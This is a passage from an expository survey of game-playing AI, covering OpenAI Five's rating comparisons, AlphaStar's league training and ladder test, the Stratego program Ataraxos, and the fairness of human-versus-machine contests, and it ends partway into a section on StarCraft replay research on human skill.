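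The public also played 35,466 cooperative games, with people and copies of the program on the same team. OpenAI Five had trained only with copies of itself as teammates, yet it could play alongside people without further training. This is modest evidence of generalisation, and Chollet's criticism leaves it out. However, these games don't measure how much the program helped its human partners.

### The distance above the champions

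OpenAI tracked the program's progress with TrueSkill, a rating system that represents each player's skill as a bell curve with a mean and a width that reflects uncertainty. An agent that acts at random has a rating of 0. A gap of about 8.3 points, equivalent to 240 Elo points, means that the stronger agent wins about 80 percent of the time. OpenAI rated new versions after they had played 750 games against reference agents of similar strength.

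On this scale, a hand-written bot that can beat beginners has a rating of about 105, and the version that beat OG has 254. An agent rated 8.3 points above another is expected to win 80 percent of their games, and the gap between these two is about 18 times that. But the reference agents were mostly earlier versions of OpenAI Five, and none were people. The ratings therefore measure how fast the program improved relative to its earlier versions, and the matches with people only roughly indicate where human teams belong on the scale. Older versions were also at a disadvantage because every agent played the latest edition of the game, which had rules and items the older versions had not trained on.

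The version of OpenAI Five that beat OG won 99.9 percent of its games against the version that had lost at The International eight months earlier, equivalent to an Elo lead of 1,200 points. If the older version was about as good as the professionals it met, the newer one should lose to such teams once in a thousand games. That rate is consistent with its 12–0 record but not with its ten straight losses to one team in the public trial. A lead over earlier versions of the same program probably overstates the lead over people, who play differently and can look for weaknesses.

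In May 2019 OpenAI began training a new agent, called Rerun, from random weights. The original OpenAI Five had been through more than twenty changes to its network, its inputs or the game itself, and each time the team had carried the old weights over to the new version. Rerun had the final set-up from the start. After two months of training, with about a fifth of the computing power used for the original, it was winning over 98 percent of its games against the version that had beaten OG, and it was still improving when OpenAI stopped the training.

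A 98 percent win rate corresponds to an Elo lead of almost 680 points. If Rerun had played OG in April, it would very probably have won 2–0 too, and the score would not have shown that it was the stronger program. A victory over champions shows that a program has reached roughly their level or passed it, but gives little idea of how far above them it is or how much it could still improve.

Rerun's lead over OpenAI Five has the same weakness as the other comparisons between versions. Rerun learned from the same kind of self-play and the same reward as OpenAI Five, so it may have had the same trouble with opponents who avoid big fights. OpenAI reported no games between Rerun and people, so it is unknown whether the team that beat OpenAI Five ten times in a row could also have beaten Rerun.

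## AlphaStar at StarCraft II

In 2019 DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league of StarCraft II's online ladder, with all three races. It played the full game, without the restrictions on characters and items that OpenAI Five needed. AlphaStar first learned from almost a million human games and then trained against a pool of opponents, some of which were there only to find its weaknesses. Its ladder results are good evidence of its strength against people who didn't know they were facing a program, but much weaker evidence of how it would have done against people who could study it.

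### Why self-play goes in circles

OpenAI Five played a fifth of its training games against older versions of itself. DeepMind tried a fuller form of this idea, called fictitious self-play, in which an agent trains equally against all its past versions. According to DeepMind's 2019 article *AlphaStar*, even this failed to produce strong StarCraft II players.

Plain self-play can go in circles, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. If an agent mostly plays rock, its next version learns to play paper, the one after that scissors, and the one after that rock again. Every version beats the one before it, so the training looks successful, but the agent is no better than when it started. StarCraft II has the same structure because its designers gave each type of unit strengths and weaknesses against the others.

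In self-play, an agent also tends to abandon strategies before it has learned to use them. Suppose an agent fights well with ground units. If it builds aircraft instead, it will probably lose at first, because it hasn't learned to fly them. Training then makes it less likely to build aircraft, and it may never carry out the thousands of correct actions needed to find out that aircraft can win.

### Learning from 971,000 replays

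Vinyals and colleagues used 971,000 recordings of ladder games by players in the top 22 percent to give AlphaStar a range of strategies from the start. They trained one network for each race to predict the players' actions. They also gave each network a summary of the player's strategy, including the first 20 units and buildings, so that it could learn many styles of play and follow a particular one when given its summary.

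The team trained the networks further on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200. The resulting agents, which had learned only by imitation, averaged a rating of 3,699 on the ladder. That placed them above 84 percent of ranked players, at the level of a good amateur.

Reinforcement learning came next. The basic reward was 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, without the extra points OpenAI Five received for gold and towers. But human games still guided the training. The agents were penalized when their action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation policy, and the main agents sometimes received a bonus for following a strategy taken from a human game.

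During training, the value estimate also used information from both sides, including units the agent couldn't see. This made it easier to tell whether an action had helped. In one test, agents trained this way won 82 percent of their games, compared with 22 percent for agents whose value estimate used only their own view. AlphaStar did not need the value estimate during real games, so this method did not let it see a human opponent's hidden units.

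### Main agents and exploiters

The league had 12 learning agents. Each race had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. The league regularly saved frozen copies of these agents and had created almost 900 players after 44 days.

The main agents had to learn to beat all opponents. They played 35 percent of their games as ordinary self-play, 50 percent against frozen players from the whole league, and 15 percent against past main agents they could no longer beat and former main exploiters.

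A main exploiter trained only against the three main agents. When it could beat all three in more than 70 percent of games, or had trained for a set time, the league saved a copy and reset the exploiter to the imitation policy to search for a weakness again. League exploiters searched for strategies that no player in the league could beat. Neither kind of exploiter had to play well in general. Similarly, the program that beat KataGo loses to beginners.

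When an agent $A$ played against the frozen players, the league chose opponent $B$ with probability

$$P(B) = \frac{f(x_B)}{\sum_C f(x_C)}$$

where $x_B$ is $A$'s estimated chance of beating $B$ and the sum covers all the candidates. The usual choice of $f$ was $(1-x)^p$, which favours opponents that $A$ finds difficult. For main exploiters and struggling main agents, the league used $x(1-x)$, which favours opponents of about equal strength.

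Suppose $A$ beats three opponents in 90, 50 and 20 percent of games, and $p$ is 2:

| $A$'s win rate | Share of games if chosen equally | Share with $(1-x)^2$ | Share with $x(1-x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |

The rule matters more in a large league. Suppose $A$ beats 99 opponents in 90 percent of games and one exploiter in only 10 percent. If the league chose opponents equally, $A$ would meet the exploiter in 1 percent of its games and could win 89 percent overall without fixing the weakness. With $(1-x)^2$, it meets the exploiter in 45 percent of its games, so fixing the weakness improves its results much more. In effect, the league trains for worst-case strength as well as average strength, though only against weaknesses that its own exploiters have found.

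### Ten wins and a loss

In December 2018 an early version of AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. Both sides played Protoss in every game, always on the same map. TLO normally played Zerg professionally, but MaNa was among the ten strongest Protoss players. Each game was against a different agent from the league, so neither player could use what he learned about an agent against it in a later game.

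DeepMind announced these results in January 2019 in an earlier article, also titled *AlphaStar* (2019), and attributed the wins to better decisions rather than faster clicking or a better view of the map. AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with MaNa's 390.

These averages don't show when the actions occurred, which differed greatly between MaNa and AlphaStar. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, found that MaNa reached his highest speeds early in the second game by flicking between groups of units without giving them orders. AlphaStar reached its highest speeds in battle. In each of its five wins over MaNa, it sustained almost 500 actions per minute or more for five seconds. In 15 games between professionals, peak speeds in battle were mostly between 200 and 350. Speed therefore probably contributed to AlphaStar's wins, although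 nobody can say how much.

AlphaStar also saw everything within its units' sight at once, while a person must move a camera around the map. On January 24 MaNa played a new version that had to use a camera, and he won by exploiting its poor handling of its units. This version had trained for only seven days, so one game isn't enough to separate the effect of the camera from the effect of less training. Korzekwa suspects both mattered, but notes that the earlier agents may have had the same weakness.

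DeepMind had estimated a rating above 7,000 for the camera version, almost equal to that of a version without a camera. AlphaStar's best rating later on the public ladder was 6,275. The conditions differed, but the gap suggests that results within the league overstated AlphaStar's strength against people. Comparisons between versions of OpenAI Five probably overstated its strength in the same way.

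### The limits in 2019

DeepMind then changed the conditions:

| | December 2018 | Ladder test, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| View | everything within its units' sight | a camera, with limited information outside it |
| Speed | looser limits | at most 22 actions in any five seconds |
| Delay | about 350 milliseconds on average | about 110 milliseconds to act on what it saw, and an average of 370 between looks |
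| Races | Protoss only | all three |
| Maps | one | four |

AlphaStar's camera was less restrictive than a human player's. According to the published paper, AlphaStar received the positions, but not the types, of enemy units outside the camera view if its own units could see them. It could also select its own units anywhere on the map. Blizzard Entertainment had told players in *DeepMind Research on Ladder*, its announcement of the test, that AlphaStar would get no information about opponents outside its camera view. In a test of agents trained only by imitation, the camera reduced the win rate against the "elite" built-in opponent from 96 to 87 percent.

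AlphaStar's cap of 22 actions in five seconds works out to 264 a minute. But one AlphaStar action can include selecting units, giving an order and choosing a target, which the game's own counter records as up to three actions. The cap therefore allows up to 792 actions per minute (APM) by the usual measure. AlphaStar stayed well below this most of the time, partly because other limits applied over longer periods, as its co-lead Oriol Vinyals told Rock Paper Shotgun.

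Vinyals and colleagues also compared "effective" actions, which exclude many redundant commands. As Terran, AlphaStar averaged 183 a minute on the ladder and people averaged 174. At the 99.9th percentile, the figures were 487 for AlphaStar and 671 for people. AlphaStar was therefore not generally faster than its opponents, though its clicks could still be more precise.

The two delays affect how quickly AlphaStar can respond to a surprise. If it looked at the game exactly every 370 milliseconds, it would see a surprise 185 milliseconds after it happened, on average. Acting would take another 110 milliseconds, for a total of about 295 milliseconds. The real average was longer because the program chose when to look next and sometimes waited several seconds.

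### Ninety anonymous games

For the ladder test, AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts against people who had opted in to being matched with it, as most players on the European server did. Blizzard Entertainment said that anonymity would encourage opponents to use their normal mix of strategies. AlphaStar did not learn from these games.

The matchmaking system chose AlphaStar's opponents and maps. AlphaStar played only on the four maps it had trained on that were still in the ladder's set of seven. Human players could also limit themselves to four.

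An intermediate version of AlphaStar played first but stayed anonymous for only 50 games. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that players noticed three accounts that had played the same number of games over a similar period. For the final version, DeepMind switched between several accounts and calculated the ratings itself from the results. It checked this method on TLO's last 200 games and got 6,334, compared with his reported average of 6,336.

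The final version played 30 games with each race:

| Race | Wins | MMR | Ranked players below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 of 30 | 6,275 | 99.93% |
| Terran | 18 of 30 | 6,048 | 99.86% |
| Zerg | 18 of 30 | 5,835 | 99.76% |

MMR works much like Elo but uses a different curve. For players whose ratings are well established, the chance that a player rated $r_1$ beats one rated $r_2$ is approximately

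$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{568}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. Against a player rated 6,000, AlphaStar's Protoss agent has a lead of 275 points. Dividing by 568 gives 0.48, and 69 percent of the curve lies below that value, so AlphaStar should win 69 percent of the games. The same lead on Elo's scale would mean 83 percent. Against TLO at his ladder rating of 6,336, the formula gives the Protoss agent a 46 percent chance and the Zerg agent 19 percent. An earlier AlphaStar had beaten him 5–0, but he was playing his second race and it had looser limits.

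Thirty games don't determine a rating precisely. By the same formula, the 95 percent intervals extend roughly 250 to 300 points in each direction. According to the paper's reporting form, 60 games would bring the uncertainty below 50 points. That looks too optimistic, since even 60 games against equal opponents leave a standard error of about 90 points.

Even at the bottom of its interval, the Zerg agent would rank above about 99.5 percent of players. But the test doesn't show exactly where AlphaStar ranks among professionals, and it gives no reason to think AlphaStar could beat the best of them. Dave Churchill, who studies AI for StarCraft, told Scientific American that AlphaStar was "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level".

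As Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge, this design does not directly measure exploitability under repeated play. A ladder opponent who found a weakness would rarely get a second chance to use it. OpenAI Five's public trial was better suited to measuring this, because people knew they were facing a program and could try again.

Korzekwa found signs of such weaknesses in ladder games that players believed they had played against AlphaStar. In some, it trapped itself inside its base with its own buildings, crowded its units into a dangerous bottleneck or kept using a failing tactic. These games came before the final version was published, but MaNa said in October that he could still see some weaknesses.

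### Which parts of the training mattered

Vinyals and colleagues trained many versions of AlphaStar, each with one part changed or removed. To save computing power, they used only Protoss games on one map and less than a tenth of the full training. They rated the results with a modified Elo formula, which the paper gives in two versions. A 400-point lead means a win rate of 73 percent under one version and 84 percent under the other, compared with 91 percent in standard Elo.

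Human data made the largest difference:

| Agent | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| "Very easy" built-in opponent | 418 |
| "Elite" built-in opponent | 603 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for moving away from the imitation policy | 1,400 |
| The same, with strategies from human games | 1,540 |

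AlphaStar improved more when training kept it close to human play than when it only started from human play. Reinforcement learning added 84 Elo points to imitation without a penalty for departing from human behaviour, and the penalty added another 380. This fits the explanation that agents abandon useful strategies too early in self-play.

The agent trained without human data was weaker than the easiest built-in opponent in the comparison. In Go, by contrast, AlphaGo Zero learned without human games and overtook the version of AlphaGo that used them. StarCraft II gives an agent far more possible actions than Go does and a much longer wait for its reward. The StarCraft II experiment was short, and it doesn't prove that learning StarCraft II without human games is impossible.

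Speed mattered less than the 2018 games might suggest. Halving the action limit lowered AlphaStar's rating only from 1,540 to 1,536. An agent with a quarter of the normal limit, about 66 actions a minute by DeepMind's count, still reached 1,419. Removing the limit altogether lowered the rating to 1,392, perhaps because the agent spent its training perfecting fights instead of learning a variety of strategies. Within these limits, then, much of AlphaStar's skill came from choosing useful actions. These results don't establish how much speed helped in the 2018 games, because these agents played other programs, not people.

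The choice of training opponents affected average strength and worst-case strength differently:

| Training opponents | Rating | Lowest win rate against its own past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, favouring the hardest | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest version, half hardest past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play produced a rating only 21 points below the best method's, but the rating did not show that the agent had forgotten how to beat some of its earlier versions. On average over the training, it won just 46 percent of its games against whichever earlier version it beat least often.

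When AlphaStar's league contained only main agents, the main agent's rating was 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1,693, and also adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The whole league's resistance to exploitation, measured separately, rose from 6 to 35 and then 62 percent. Some of the gain may come from extra computing power, since each exploiter needed its own training.

### Three million cycles

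Vinyals and colleagues also measured non-transitivity in the full league by counting cycles of three agents in which each beat the next in at least 70 percent of games. They found around 3,000,000 cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone.

A league of 900 players contains about 121 million possible trios. If the count covers all of them, roughly one trio in 40 forms a cycle. Elo's formula would predict the wrong favourite in at least one pairing in each cycle.

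This is much stronger evidence than the three-program example from Go, which depended on a few games. But most of the cycles come from how DeepMind built the league. Exploiters specialise in beating particular opponents and are often easy to beat in other ways. The main agents were trained to beat everyone, and newer ones consistently beat older ones.

People on the ladder may be more like the main agents, since they also need to beat whoever they meet. Win rates for strong human players and for AlphaStar closely followed the MMR formula. There could still be cycles between particular people, because averages over many opponents can fit the formula even when some pairings don't.

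### StarCraft II programs since 2019

DeepMind considered its StarCraft II challenge complete. Other developers found that reproducing the league took a lot of computation. *Grandmaster*-level training had used 12 agents at once. *TStarBot-X* (2020), about a program from the Chinese company Tencent, reports that a single training period for the exploiters would have taken more than ten days on Tencent's hardware. With shorter periods, the exploiters were too weak to challenge the main agent, so the developers added new kinds of exploiter that stayed closer to its level.

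Another Chinese company, SenseTime, released the open-source program DI-Star in 2021. *TacticCraft* (2025) builds on DI-Star so that it changes its tactics in response to written instructions. The aim is variety and a more human style of play, not a higher win rate.

A newer approach is to have an AI system write the player. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) gave coding agents access to StarCraft II and an empty program file. The agents ran their own experiments and wrote a program, which then played without further help from the model. GPT-6 Astra wrote three programs to play the hardest built-in opponent, which cheats. The programs played 16 test games each and won 16, 5 and 12 of them. The programs that an earlier model, Fable 5, wrote for this opponent won no games.

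These results show rapid progress in writing game programs, but they can't be compared with AlphaStar's ladder rating. Built-in opponents follow fixed rules, and AlphaStar's imitation-only Protoss agent beat the elite built-in opponent in 96 percent of games even though its ladder rating was only 3,607. Language models that play the game directly also mostly face built-in opponents or one another in tests, as in *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025). No published ladder test of a later program appears to match AlphaStar's.

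### Ataraxos and hidden pieces

A more recent result comes from Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. Players learn what a piece is only when it fights. The pieces can be arranged in more than 10^33 ways, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em. DeepMind's DeepNash had reached human expert level, according to *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), but the best human players were still stronger.

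*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that learned Stratego without human games. To prevent cycles, its training damped changes in the policy instead of using a league. A penalty pulled the policy towards random moves, and both the penalty and the size of each update shrank as training progressed.

In rock-paper-scissors, such a penalty discourages an agent that favours rock from switching completely to paper. Its swings between options become smaller, and it can settle near playing each one a third of the time. AlphaStar's penalty for moving away from human play had a similar form, but it kept the agent close to strategies that people used.

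Ataraxos also uses search, which AlphaStar did not. A second network estimates the opponent's hidden pieces from the game so far. The program samples many possible arrangements, plays out each candidate move in them and averages the predicted results. It then shifts its policy towards the better moves and picks one at random according to the new probabilities, because an opponent could predict a player who always bluffed in the same situations.

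The program played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4, a score of 85 percent with draws counted as half. An equal player would win at least 15 of the 16 decisive games about once in 3,900 attempts. The games weren't independent, since Niemeijer could change his approach, but that should have helped him. Top Stratego players usually score much closer to one another because even good bluffs sometimes fail.

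The design also makes this a better test of exploitability than AlphaStar's ladder games. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses, knew the program would not adapt to him, and earned $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. He still won only once, which makes an easy exploit unlikely. The result doesn't rule out a less obvious exploit, because one person can't search as thoroughly as a program trained against a frozen copy.

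Training Ataraxos cost a few thousand dollars, and its computing cost was about one five-hundredth of DeepNash's. Sokota and colleagues used the same methods to beat three of the top four players of Barrage, a faster form of Stratego in which each player has eight pieces. They also set new records among programs in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third. These games are all turn-based, and the methods rely on a fast simulator, so the results don't show that they would work in StarCraft II.

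## Whether a contest between a person and a machine can be fair

Between AlphaStar's first matches and its ladder test, DeepMind restricted it to a camera view and tightened its speed limits, which made the comparison with people fairer. Canaan and colleagues argue that no such adjustments could make such a contest completely fair. They are right if a contest is fair only when it could settle whether a machine has human-level intelligence. But many contests are meant to answer a narrower question, and sometimes they can do so even under unequal conditions.

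### Seven kinds of fairness

People usually call a contest unfair when something that shouldn't affect the game gives one side a large advantage. Nobody objects that strength decides weightlifting, but chess would be unfair if the better weightlifter started with better pieces. Canaan and colleagues list seven ways in which a person and a program can be unequal. (An earlier draft had six and left out the psychological one.)

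| Kind of fairness | What has to be equal | Example of a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Input | the information each side receives, and its form | OpenAI Five saw the health of every visible unit at once, while a person has to click on them one by one |
| Output | the available actions, and their speed and precision | OpenAI Five named an ability and a target, while a person has to press keys and aim a mouse |
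| Experience | time spent on this game and similar ones | AlphaGo had played far more games than Lee Sedol |
| Knowledge | access to what others have worked out | Deep Blue had a database of openings and endgames, which a human player may not consult during a match |
| Compute | computing power | AlphaGo's search resembles giving a person spare boards on which to try out moves |
| Psychological | the effects of fear, stress and tiredness | Kasparov needed rest and Deep Blue did not |
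| Common sense | knowledge of the wider world | a person new to a video game guesses that coins are worth collecting and fire is not |

Some of these differences hardly matter in a given game. A person placed AlphaGo's stones on the board, but a camera and a robot arm would not have made the program better at Go or the match fairer. Other differences favour people, who usually have a large advantage in common sense.

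Contests between people mostly regulate input and output, for example through weight classes and bans on performance-enhancing drugs. The other differences count as skill. Spectators admire a player who knows more openings or stays calm under pressure, but they may call the same advantages unfair in a program.

Canaan and colleagues consider two ways to remove the inequality and find that both lead to absurd results. Organisers could give the human player the machine's aids, starting with notes and spare boards. Taken far enough, this would give the person a complete game-playing program, and the same algorithm would choose both sides' moves. Organisers could instead forbid the machine any technique that seems unfair. But every program works by following instructions, so a critic could dismiss each technique in turn as mere calculation until no machine achievement counted.

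Some differences between people and programs would be hard to remove even in principle. Programmers could make a program err at tense moments to imitate nerves, but that would defeat the purpose of building a strong player. To match a person's experience and common sense, a program would need something like a human life. Canaan and colleagues conclude that a completely fair opponent would have to be "essentially equivalent to a flesh and blood human".

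### Fifty thousand games and a hundred million

The person and the machine differ greatly in experience. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) estimates that Lee Sedol had played about 50,000 games in his life, or four or five a day for 30 years, and that AlphaGo had played 100 million or more.

No similar estimate appears to exist for Dota 2 or StarCraft II professionals, so the table uses a hypothetical player who has played eight hours a day for ten years, which adds up to 3.3 years of continuous play.

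| Program | Practice | Compared with a person |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, the version that beat Lee | 100 million games or more | at least 2,000 times Lee's total |
| AlphaGo Zero after three days | 4.9 million games | about 100 times Lee's total |
| OpenAI Five, the version that beat OG | 45,000 years | about 13,500 times the invented professional's |
| AlphaStar, each agent in December 2018 | up to 200 years | up to 60 times the invented professional's |

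These ratios depend heavily on which games one counts. *Algorithms for Adaptive Game-playing Agents* (Justesen, 2019) gives AlphaGo's total as 1.28 million games, only 26 times Lee's. That figure seems to cover just the self-play that trained the 2016 program's policy. Adding the 30 million games DeepMind generated for the value network raises the ratio to more than 600.

The totals also leave out what each side learned from others. Lee studied games he never played and openings that people had refined over centuries. AlphaStar's 200 years don't include the 971,000 human games it learned from first. The machines' totals combine experience from many games running at once, which is how OpenAI Five collected about 180 years of play a day.

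People also bring knowledge from outside the game. In the Atari game Frostbite, the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* reports that two of its authors watched about two minutes of expert play on YouTube, then scored 7,810 and 6,710 points within 20 minutes of practice. A professional games tester had averaged 4,335. The deep networks of the time did worse than people even after almost a thousand hours of play.

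The only players were two researchers testing their own argument, but the gap is too large for that to explain it. The gap still doesn't show how quickly people learn from nothing, because both players already understood jumping, ice and the idea of a goal. The paper accepts this objection and includes it in its argument, since people "never start completely from scratch".

Madan (2020), in *Considerations for Comparing Video Game AI Agents with Humans*, adds that evolution has shaped the human brain in ways that make the difference in practice hard to evaluate. Nobody knows how many games of self-play would equal that inheritance. Because the two sides start from such different places, the ratios are poor evidence of how much better people are at learning, though they strongly support the claim that these training methods need a great deal of play.

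### Judging the match and ignoring the training

Madan doesn't object to the machines' extra practice. He thinks researchers should care mainly about the decision-making strategies a program has when they test it, and less about how many matches it took to learn them. *When Are We Done with Games?* (2019), by Justesen and two colleagues, proposes a rule for contests based on a similar idea. It treats each competitor as a black box, ignoring its training, knowledge and common sense, and considers only differences in perception and movement and the conditions of the competition. Human tournaments work much the same way, since organisers don't ask how long each player has practised.

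Justesen divides the conditions of a contest into two groups. Extrinsic factors concern the format, such as the number of games and opponents. In chess, White has a slight advantage, so players take turns playing White in a match. Intrinsic factors are settings inside the game, such as maps, races and heroes. On this view, a contest is fair if it uses the same format and settings as serious contests between people, and if the machine has no advantage in perception or movement.

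By this standard, AlphaGo competed fairly. It played the full game under official rules, and Lee could prepare by studying its published games against Fan Hui. OpenAI Five did not compete fairly against OG, because the match allowed only 17 heroes. The two teams also played a single series, without the earlier rounds of a tournament.

AlphaStar's 5–0 wins in 2018 fell short of a fair contest in several ways. Professionals normally play on several maps against all three races, and they know their opponents' styles. MaNa said he was "completely in the dark" about AlphaStar, while DeepMind had chosen him in advance. He also hadn't warmed up, and the match used an older version of the game than he was used to. The later ladder test was closer to normal competition, but players on an anonymous ladder don't need to change strategy between games against the same opponent, as they do in a championship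 series.

Justesen also argues that developers are not part of the competitor and should leave the program alone until the contest is over, even though one could compare their changes to advice from a coach. In 2017, for example, OpenAI updated its one-on-one Dota 2 bot between series against different professionals.

The black-box rule is a sensible way to decide whether a program could win a championship, but which advantages it corrects for is a matter of convention. It corrects for a machine's advantage in mouse control but not for its advantage in amount of practice, mainly because human competitors all have human hands.

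A contest is less useful for learning how a program decides. Madan discusses the Rubik's Cube, which people usually solve in 40 to 60 moves, although no position needs more than 20. A program that looked up the best solution in a table of all 4.3 × 10^19 positions would beat every human solver without planning. In an ordinary contest, nobody could distinguish it from a program that worked out each solution. To study decision-making strategies, as Madan wants, researchers have to look inside the program or test it on problems its training did not cover.

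### Giving the person better tools

Organisers could help the human player instead of slowing the machine down. Madan suggests tool-assisted play, in which a person slows the game down and times each button press to a single frame. Some players already do this to finish old video games as fast as possible.

The choice of human benchmark can matter greatly. In the Atari game Seaquest, DeepMind compared its program with a professional tester who scored 20,182 points. Madan cites a human record of 276,510 and a tool-assisted score of 999,999, the maximum possible. These scores may not be directly comparable, because the tester's games were probably limited to five minutes, as they were in Frostbite. Even so, beating a tester who may not have been an expert at the game is weak evidence that a program is superhuman.

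Tool assistance would be harder to use in StarCraft II. Slowing the game down would give a person more time both to think and to click, so an improvement could come from either. Slowing the game also wouldn't make mouse clicks more accurate. But professionals could play the same program at full speed and at half speed. If they did no better at half speed, the program's lead would probably not come mainly from fast reactions.

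### Letting the machine use its advantages

If the aim is to solve problems, researchers may have no reason to slow a program to human speed. The writer Haomiao Huang, cited by Canaan and colleagues, defended AlphaStar's precise control of its units this way. He argued that DeepMind wanted methods for complex problems outside games, so it was good that the program found a strategy that made the most of its abilities. Canaan and colleagues agree that it could be very useful outside games for a program to handle more information and act more often than a person can.

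On this view, cost matters more than equal reaction times. A program that plays better than any person may still be impractical if running it costs several times as much as hiring someone. Even if Huang is right, fast clicking isn't evidence of good strategy. AlphaStar's wins in 2018 could show that DeepMind had solved a hard control problem without showing that the program planned better than MaNa.

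### What an unequal contest can show

The argument of Canaan and colleagues gives reason to doubt that a machine has human-level intelligence because it won, but it doesn't rule out every comparison. Two human players also differ in practice, knowledge and nerves, and people still learn something when one beats the other. Canaan and colleagues themselves say that unfair benchmarks have value, partly because researchers usually follow a success with programs that need less human expertise, less training data or less speed.

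An unequal condition mainly weakens a result when it favours the winner. AlphaStar could see more of the map than MaNa, so its wins may not have come from better decisions. AlphaGo gave Crazy Stone four extra stones and still won most of the games, so the handicap strengthened the evidence that AlphaGo was the better player.

Whether an inequality matters also depends on what the contest is meant to find out. No tournament would give a player unlimited access to a frozen copy of the opponent, but that access was a good way for Wang and colleagues to find out whether KataGo had a serious weakness.

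When a contest is unfair in one respect, researchers can also test that respect separately. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, includes among its milestones a program that beats the best StarCraft II players at least half the time when given only video of the screen. Such a program's results would support a claim about perception that AlphaStar's results cannot.

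### Conditions to report

Readers can judge these inequalities only if they know about them. Volz and Naujoks proposed in 2020 that researchers describe the problem, the program and the way they measured its performance. Their proposal is mainly for benchmarks, in which programs take a varied set of tests, so it doesn't cover a human opponent's preparation. The last two rows of this table add conditions that Justesen discusses:

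| What to report | Example of why it matters |
|---|---|
| The information the program received and the actions it could take | MaNa beat a version of AlphaStar that had to use a camera, after losing to versions that did not |
| The settings and rules of the game | OpenAI Five's results cover 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes |
| Hardware and computation, separately for training and play | AlphaGo Zero used 4 chips during play, while the version that beat Lee used 48 |
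| Human knowledge built into the program | people wrote OpenAI Five's detailed reward |
| Opponents, number of games and method of combining scores | OpenAI Five's 99.4 percent win rate depended on which members of the public chose to play |
| What each side knew about the other | Lee could study AlphaGo's earlier games, but MaNa knew almost nothing about AlphaStar |
| Changes to the program during the contest | Sumail beat an older version of OpenAI's bot but not the updated one |

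Volz and Naujoks also recommend varying the tests, because repeating a game on one map reduces the effect of luck but doesn't show how a program would do on others. They warn that even a well-described match against a champion is hard to generalise from, because there is usually only one program that can play at that level and testing variations of it costs too much.

Sokota and colleagues' account of the Stratego match between Ataraxos and Pim Niemeijer is a good example of how to report the conditions a human player faced. They report how long Niemeijer had to prepare, what he was paid and what he knew about the program, so readers can see that several of the conditions favoured him.

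## What players' records in StarCraft and Dota show about human skill

Psychologists have used detailed records of play from StarCraft II and Dota 2 to study attention, ageing and intelligence in thousands of players. In StarCraft II, one of the best predictors of a player's league is how quickly they act after looking at a new part of the map, and players past their mid-twenties are slower to do this. Researchers disagree about whether high-ranked players do better on intelligence tests, partly because the studies include only people who kept playing.

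### What a replay file contains

StarCraft II saves a replay file after each game. The file lists what the players did and when, rather than storing video, and the game recreates the match by carrying out the same commands again. Software can extract every order, unit selection and camera movement from the file, along with the use of hotkeys, which are keys that a player assigns to groups of units or buildings to select them instantly.

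Thompson, Blair and colleagues (2013), in *Video Game Telemetry as a Critical Tool*, counted an average of 1,635 moves per player in a game, compared with about 40 in chess. The players make these moves in ordinary games that they want to win, so researchers get a natural record of skilled behaviour without bringing anyone into a laboratory. They can also use public collections such as *SC2EGSet*, which contains 17,895 tournament replays from 2016 to 2022. (AlphaStar's developers used replays for a different purpose, to train a program to imitate people.)

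A replay does not record a player's eye movements or reasons for acting. Researchers infer attention from where the player points the camera, which shows less than 5 percent of a typical map in detail.

### From camera movements to response times

Thompson and colleagues adapted a method from eye-tracking research. They treated the camera as resting on one place, a "fixation", if it stayed within a small area for at least 230 milliseconds or so. They measured the size of that area as

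$$D = (x_{\max} - x_{\min}) + (y_{\max} - y_{\min})$$

and allowed a maximum of 6 map units. Suppose the camera moves from (40, 60) to (42, 61) and then (41, 63). The horizontal range is 2 and the vertical range is 3, so $D$ is 5 and all three positions belong to one fixation. If the camera then moves to (45, 63), $D$ rises to 8 and the fixation ends.

A perception-action cycle is a fixation during which the player does something. These cycles took up about 87 percent of playing time. A typical Bronze player spent five seconds on each cycle and made slightly more than four actions. Professionals made a similar number of actions in about half the time.

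The delay between the start of a fixation and the first action averaged 720 milliseconds across all players. This can't be compared directly with OpenAI Five's reaction time of 217 milliseconds, because the StarCraft player chose to move the camera and may already know what is there, but may also need to decide what to do.

The study used 15 measures in all:

| Aspect of play | Measures |
|---|---|
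| Looking and acting | delay before the first action, actions per cycle, cycles per minute, gap between cycles |
| General speed | actions per minute |
| Hotkeys | how often the player assigns them, how often the player selects with them, how many different ones the player uses |
| Attention to the wider map | attack and movement orders given on the mini-map (a small overview in the corner of the screen), share of the map viewed |
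| Economy and army | workers built per minute, types of unit built, use of units and abilities that need careful targeting |

Of the 15 measures, the rate of building workers comes closest to measuring planning. Workers gather the resources needed to build an army later, and a player has to remember to keep building them while fighting elsewhere. But none of the measures shows whether an attack was a good idea. They mostly describe how efficiently a StarCraft player carries out a strategy, whereas programs can score the quality of a professional's Go moves.

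### Different predictors in different leagues

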